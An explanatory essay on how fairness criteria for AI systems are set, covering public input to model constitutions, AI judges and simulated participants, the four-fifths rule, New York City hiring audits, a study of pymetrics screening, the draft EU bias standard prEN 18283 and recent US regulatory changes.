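Deployers, the organizations that use a model for a particular purpose, could do much of the work. A bank knows its applicants and how a refusal affects them, while the model's developer does not. If a thousand deployers split the 28,500 hours equally, each would spend 28.5 hours, a modest burden for a bank or a hospital. EU law already divides some duties between developers and deployers.

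However, a deployer often can't see the training data, and the developer may change the model after the test. Some uses have no deployer who could test the model. A manager who pastes ten résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best three won't consult a panel of job applicants about fairness. Only the developer can set limits on uses like this one, so the model's general rules are important.

### Public input to a model's general rules

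Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to let the public write one. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution, trained a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, on it, and compared that version with one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written.

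The version with the public constitution showed less bias on BBQ across all nine social categories and was equally good at language and mathematics. This result is promising, but it depends on a general benchmark that may not predict bias in actual uses. The participants were all American, while people around the world use such models. The public had some influence on later models, since Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but Anthropic made the final decision.

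Because one exercise covers every use, such public input is cheap to run but can settle only broad principles. A constitution may require a model to be impartial, but the manager with ten résumés still doesn't know whether that means equal selection rates or equal true positive rates. The benchmarks for difference awareness raise a similar problem. A principle against treating groups differently would make models worse at explaining employment law, and one in favor of recognizing differences could lead to the excesses seen in GPT-5.6 Luna's answers on affirmative action. A public panel could review examples of both kinds of error before voting.

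### AI judges and simulated participants

Anthis and colleagues suggest using AI to do some of the evaluation, since people can't keep up with the number of uses. A language model could judge thousands of outputs against criteria that people have written, generate test questions or simulate participants. They acknowledge the danger of "bias all the way down", in which one model fails to detect another's faults because it has the same ones.

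An AI judge is the easiest of these to check. People can assess a few hundred of the same outputs, and an evaluator can compare their verdicts with the judge's for each group separately, because overall agreement can hide different error rates between groups. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 10% of good reference letters for men as unenthusiastic, but 20% of those for women. A model that writes equally good letters for both would then appear to have a 10-point gap. A judge that leans toward equal treatment, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on stereotypes, could also mark a justified distinction as bias.

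Turning people's accounts into tests is harder. In *GPT is not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to help build a benchmark on antisemitism from a survey of Jewish people. They found its output unacceptably poor and concluded that it couldn't replace human annotators on such topics. Current models are far more capable and may not fail in the same way, but the finding is a reason to check their output.

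Simulated participants can match real people fairly well when they are based on a lot of information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in the role of each person. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right.

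Simulating a panel saves time only if the interviews are reused, because a two-hour interview takes longer than a 95-minute session about credit. Interviewing eighteen people would take 36 hours in total, and their simulations could then comment on a thousand uses. But the survey covered familiar social and political topics, and the simulations may not be as accurate about a choice between equalized odds and predictive parity, which most interviewees had probably never considered.

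Simpler simulations give the model only a description, such as "a Black woman", and are less reliable. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers could resemble what outsiders think about a group more than what its members say, and they varied less than real people's answers. A simulated panel of welfare claimants might therefore repeat what other people imagine claimants want. It would also tend to miss problems that only an unusual participant would notice.

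Simulated negotiation adds another distortion. Some of the models that Tang and colleagues tested held their positions more firmly when they played a Black person than when they played a white one. If a city used these models to simulate a debate about a fraud detector, the outcome could depend on this difference rather than on what Black or white residents believe.

Even an accurate simulation would serve only some purposes of participation. It could help experts anticipate objections, decide which uses most urgently need a real panel, or draft better questions for that panel. But a claimant has a right to influence a decision about her, and a simulation could not satisfy it because she would have no chance to change her mind after hearing other people, or to refuse the system.

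## What laws and technical standards fix and what they leave open

Lawmakers write rules for uses they can't list in advance, a difficulty they share with developers of general-purpose models. A fairness rule can specify which groups to compare, which metric to use, how large a gap to accept, what steps to follow and who makes the remaining choices, but most rules specify only some of these.

### The four-fifths rule in practice

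The four-fifths rule fixes a metric, the impact ratio, and a tolerance, a minimum ratio of 0.8. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The hiring software from the first section selects 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, so B's ratio is 20 / 50 = 0.4, half the required 0.8. The software fails even though it selects 80% of the qualified people in each group. To pass while still selecting 50 people in A, the employer would have to select 40 in B, at least 20 of them unqualified.

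A low ratio can be due to chance, so investigators also test whether the gap is statistically significant:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p̂ (1 − p̂) (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. For the hiring software, z is about 4.4. If the software had selected 5 of 10 people in A and 2 of 10 in B, the ratio would still be 0.4, but z would be only 1.4.

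The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so it can miss a large gap in rejection rates when most people are selected. A tool that accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects people in the second group four times as often.

A practice that fails the test may still be legal. The employer can defend it as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the dispute may then depend on whether a less discriminatory method would serve the same need. The final judgment therefore depends on the job, even though the test uses the same number for every employer.

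### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies specifically to hiring tools and requires an independent audit and publication of the results. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists the figures such audits report: the impact ratio and each group's selection rate or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group with a favorable score.

The law specifies the metric but not what value is acceptable. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case. The audit also covers only one kind of unfairness. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that a tool can pass a check based on demographic parity while other forms of discrimination persist.

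### Four million applications

An audit's result also depends on which applications the auditor counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the others.

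Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The vendor's researchers had earlier published pooled figures that also met this threshold. But US guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a ratio for every position with enough data. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

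| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

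Adverse impact against Black applicants occurred in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Even combining positions within an occupation hid most of these disparities. The combined ratio for Black applicants in computing was 0.81, just above the cutoff. Only architecture and engineering fell below it, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that category had ten positions or fewer for each group.

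### How pooled figures hide gaps

Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) that the average can look balanced if a model selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Such opposite gaps are probably only part of the explanation, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction, as in this invented example.

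| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Group B fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs but has a higher overall selection rate than Group A, because most Group B applicants apply for the job with the higher selection rate.

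New York's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to pool all of this data, and they want auditors to report each position separately. An employer that relies on a pooled audit takes a risk, because in Bana's view the hiring firm is legally exposed, not its vendor.

Testing each position separately leaves less data for each test, as with small clinics, so positions with few applicants are unlikely to fail. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, partly because only 40% of applicants reported their race. The study therefore probably undercounts adverse impact.

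The study has other limits. Games may work differently from résumé screening, and many of the applicants lived outside the United States, so some of the gaps may not matter under US law. Bommasani and colleagues also didn't know which applicants would have done the jobs well, so they couldn't compare true positive rates or tell whether an employer could have justified a gap.

Auditing each position separately also misses people whom many employers reject. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. To find this pattern, an auditor has to follow the same person across employers, which neither the four-fifths rule nor New York's law requires.

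### The draft European standard

The EU's AI Act does not specify a fairness metric. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that set out the technical details at the European Commission's request. A provider who follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers (Davis and Schmidt, *Standardised bias?*, 2025).

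The draft standard on bias is called prEN 18283. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, lists an English draft dated November. According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes language, property and birth as well as sex and race
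2. choose a metric for each risk and justify it
3. set tolerances before testing
4. test the data and the system's output
5. record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation

The draft recommends but does not require testing what happens in the real world. A provider could therefore find equal error rates in a risk tool's output and never learn that officials act on its warnings more often for one group.

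Every provider follows the same procedure but can choose its own fairness metric. One company could choose equal true positive rates for its hiring tool, another could choose predictive parity, and both could comply. DIN's summary of the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies also have a role in defining which bias counts as unwanted.

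The draft could be stricter than the four-fifths rule in one respect, because providers have to show that a system is acceptable and can't just presume it. Suppose a provider sets a tolerance of 5 points and finds a gap of 3, with a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points. The true gap could be as large as 7, so this result isn't enough if the provider has to show statistically that the gap is within the tolerance. A small sample would then count against the provider, whereas it helps the employer under the US significance test.

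| | Four-fifths rule | New York City's law | Draft prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | fixed by law | fixed by law | chosen by the provider, starting from a fixed list |
| Metric | ratio of selection rates | ratio of selection rates | chosen and justified by the provider |
| Tolerance | ratio of at least 0.8 | none | set by the provider before testing |
| Procedure | ratio and significance test for each job | independent audit, published results | fixed steps and a bias profile |
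| Who assesses the result | agencies and courts | readers of the published audit | usually the provider, with authorities able to check |

Other standards take a similar approach. BSI, the British standards body, says the companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Danish Standards says its own specification on AI bias gives no guidance on what is fair, but helps readers decide in light of the law and their own values.

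The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit, education and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. Deployers' duties also moved, and Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives the December 2027 date for their checks on fundamental rights.

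### Flexibility and secrecy

Layered standards fix a procedure for everyone and leave the metric to each use. The argument for them is that no single document could list the right metric for every system. Davis and Schmidt think European standards could fail by being too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. In a discussion paper, the French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) similarly treats the choice of metric as a balance between fairness, performance and inclusion, and wants institutions to make that balance explicit.

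Critics want the law to specify more. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's lack of specific metrics a critical gap and sketches a quantified framework. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* warns that if vendors build parts of one hiring system and each optimizes a different metric, the finished system may not meet any coherent standard.

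Setting tolerances before testing makes it harder for a provider to pick a metric its tool will pass, but a provider that has sold earlier versions may already know which metrics the tool passes. Independent checks would help, yet most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare don't need an outside audit before deployment. Providers can also declare that a system isn't high-risk.

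Napolitano's most serious objection is that affected people have no right to learn in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, what biases it found or what gap it considered acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant may get some explanation of the decision about her, but she can't tell whether the provider of the employer's tool accepted a gap of 2 points or 20. Publishing the profile would keep the draft's flexibility and let outsiders question the provider's choices, but it wouldn't give them the power to change those choices.

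Discrimination law still applies when a system meets its provider's own fairness standard. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the AI Act regulates bias as a matter of product safety and leaves the legal judgment about discrimination to existing EU law. But that law can only be enforced once someone finds the discrimination. In France, Facebook showed 93% of its ads for preschool teachers to women, and only 6% of its ads for mechanics. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory, but only after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. Meta replied that its algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an ad, and a company free to choose its own fairness objective might choose that goal.

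### Thirteen practitioners and a checklist

A layered standard works only if companies fit it to each use. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 AI practitioners from seven organizations approached a similar task, adapting a general fairness checklist to their own work. The researchers had previously designed the checklist, which covers six phases, from imagining a system to monitoring it after launch. In interviews of about an hour, they asked each practitioner to adapt it while thinking aloud and to sketch how their team would do so.

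Participants in the study by Madaio et al. added concerns specific to their fields to the fairness checklist, such as US rules on medical privacy, and asked whether they could skip or regroup items. Some wanted to add the checklist to existing privacy reviews because their colleagues were tired of reviews. Madaio et al. warn that teams can then overlook fairness and focus on privacy.

Turning general questions into tasks was harder. One participant loved the item on who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. Responsibilities were also unclear. Most participants thought project or product managers should adapt the checklist, but many didn't know who would decide whether a team had completed an item. One said the template didn't improve because nobody clearly owned it.

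Participants thought that discussing the checklist would make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a shared vocabulary. For example, a team that had agreed why its model needed data on race could refer back to that decision later. These expected benefits are a reason not to give teams a finished list of metrics, even if experts could write one.

Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before, so much of the evidence is about what people expected to do. The study didn't measure whether any system became fairer, but it does suggest where providers could have difficulty applying prEN 18283, since they must also turn broad risks into specific tests and decide who approves them. Few participants described bringing in outside experts, although one wanted nurses, clinicians and billing staff to take part. A company could follow every step of the European draft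 without asking a patient or job applicant which errors matter most.

### Who writes the standards

Affected people could instead have a say in the general standard. Under the European system, expert committees draft a text, the public can comment, and national standards bodies vote on it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation commented on a working draft of prEN 18283 that circulated in March 2026. The confederation had five weeks to respond and proposed more guidance on mitigating bias.

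A union can speak for workers, but welfare claimants and people seeking loans may have no similar organization with the time and expertise to follow a technical committee's work. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, commenting on a draft counts as consultation, because the bodies that vote can ignore the comments.

Davis and Schmidt question whether standards organizations have the legitimacy to settle moral questions that lawmakers left open. Experts lack a mandate to answer these questions alone, but they may never finish if they wait for everyone to agree. In January 2025 the Commission released draft instructions for CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. That could improve the text, but consulting experts on rights is not the same as consulting the people whose rights are at stake.

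The process is also hard to follow from outside. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Commission had proposed faster drafting and wider participation by smaller firms. Smaller firms would bring different views of what is practical, but they too build and sell products, so their participation doesn't replace that of affected people. Faster drafting could leave volunteers less time to comment.

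### When governments change the criterion

Officials can remove a numerical threshold that their predecessors set. The four-fifths rule, for example, comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to explain how employers should test their selection methods. The rule supports claims of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it causes unjustified harm to a protected group, even when nobody intends to discriminate.

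In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 targeted this doctrine. On December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2 to 1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The agency had earlier projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. National Law Review quotes the EEOC's statement that other agencies could continue to interpret and apply the guidelines.

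Disparate-impact liability remains part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act despite the vote. From January, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 could still face a lawsuit, but the EEOC would no longer have a published number to compare it with. Someone who considers the four-fifths rule crude could welcome its removal and still want courts to examine unequal selection rates. But the agency did not replace the rule with a better test.

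Evidence may also become scarcer. On the same day, the EEOC ended a rule, in place for six decades, that made tens of thousands of employers file reports on the demographic makeup of their staff, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show an employer's selection rates. But they could help an agency decide which companies to examine, for instance if one employed far fewer Black workers than its competitors.

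States have moved in the opposite direction. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states affirmed in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal and state laws still prohibit unjustified disparate impacts. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also describe the justification for a disparity as "context-specific", because the needs of a particular business or profession may excuse effects that would otherwise be unlawful.

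A national employer may therefore face officials who disagree about whether to pursue the same gap. One agency could withdraw its support for the four-fifths rule in a single vote, even though the rule looked like a universal criterion for American hiring. Title VII is harder to change because Congress would have to amend it or the courts reinterpret it. A minimum standard meant to protect minorities is safer in a statute than in an agency's guidelines, but legislators have to write it in terms broad enough to last, so someone else must again choose the metric and tolerance.
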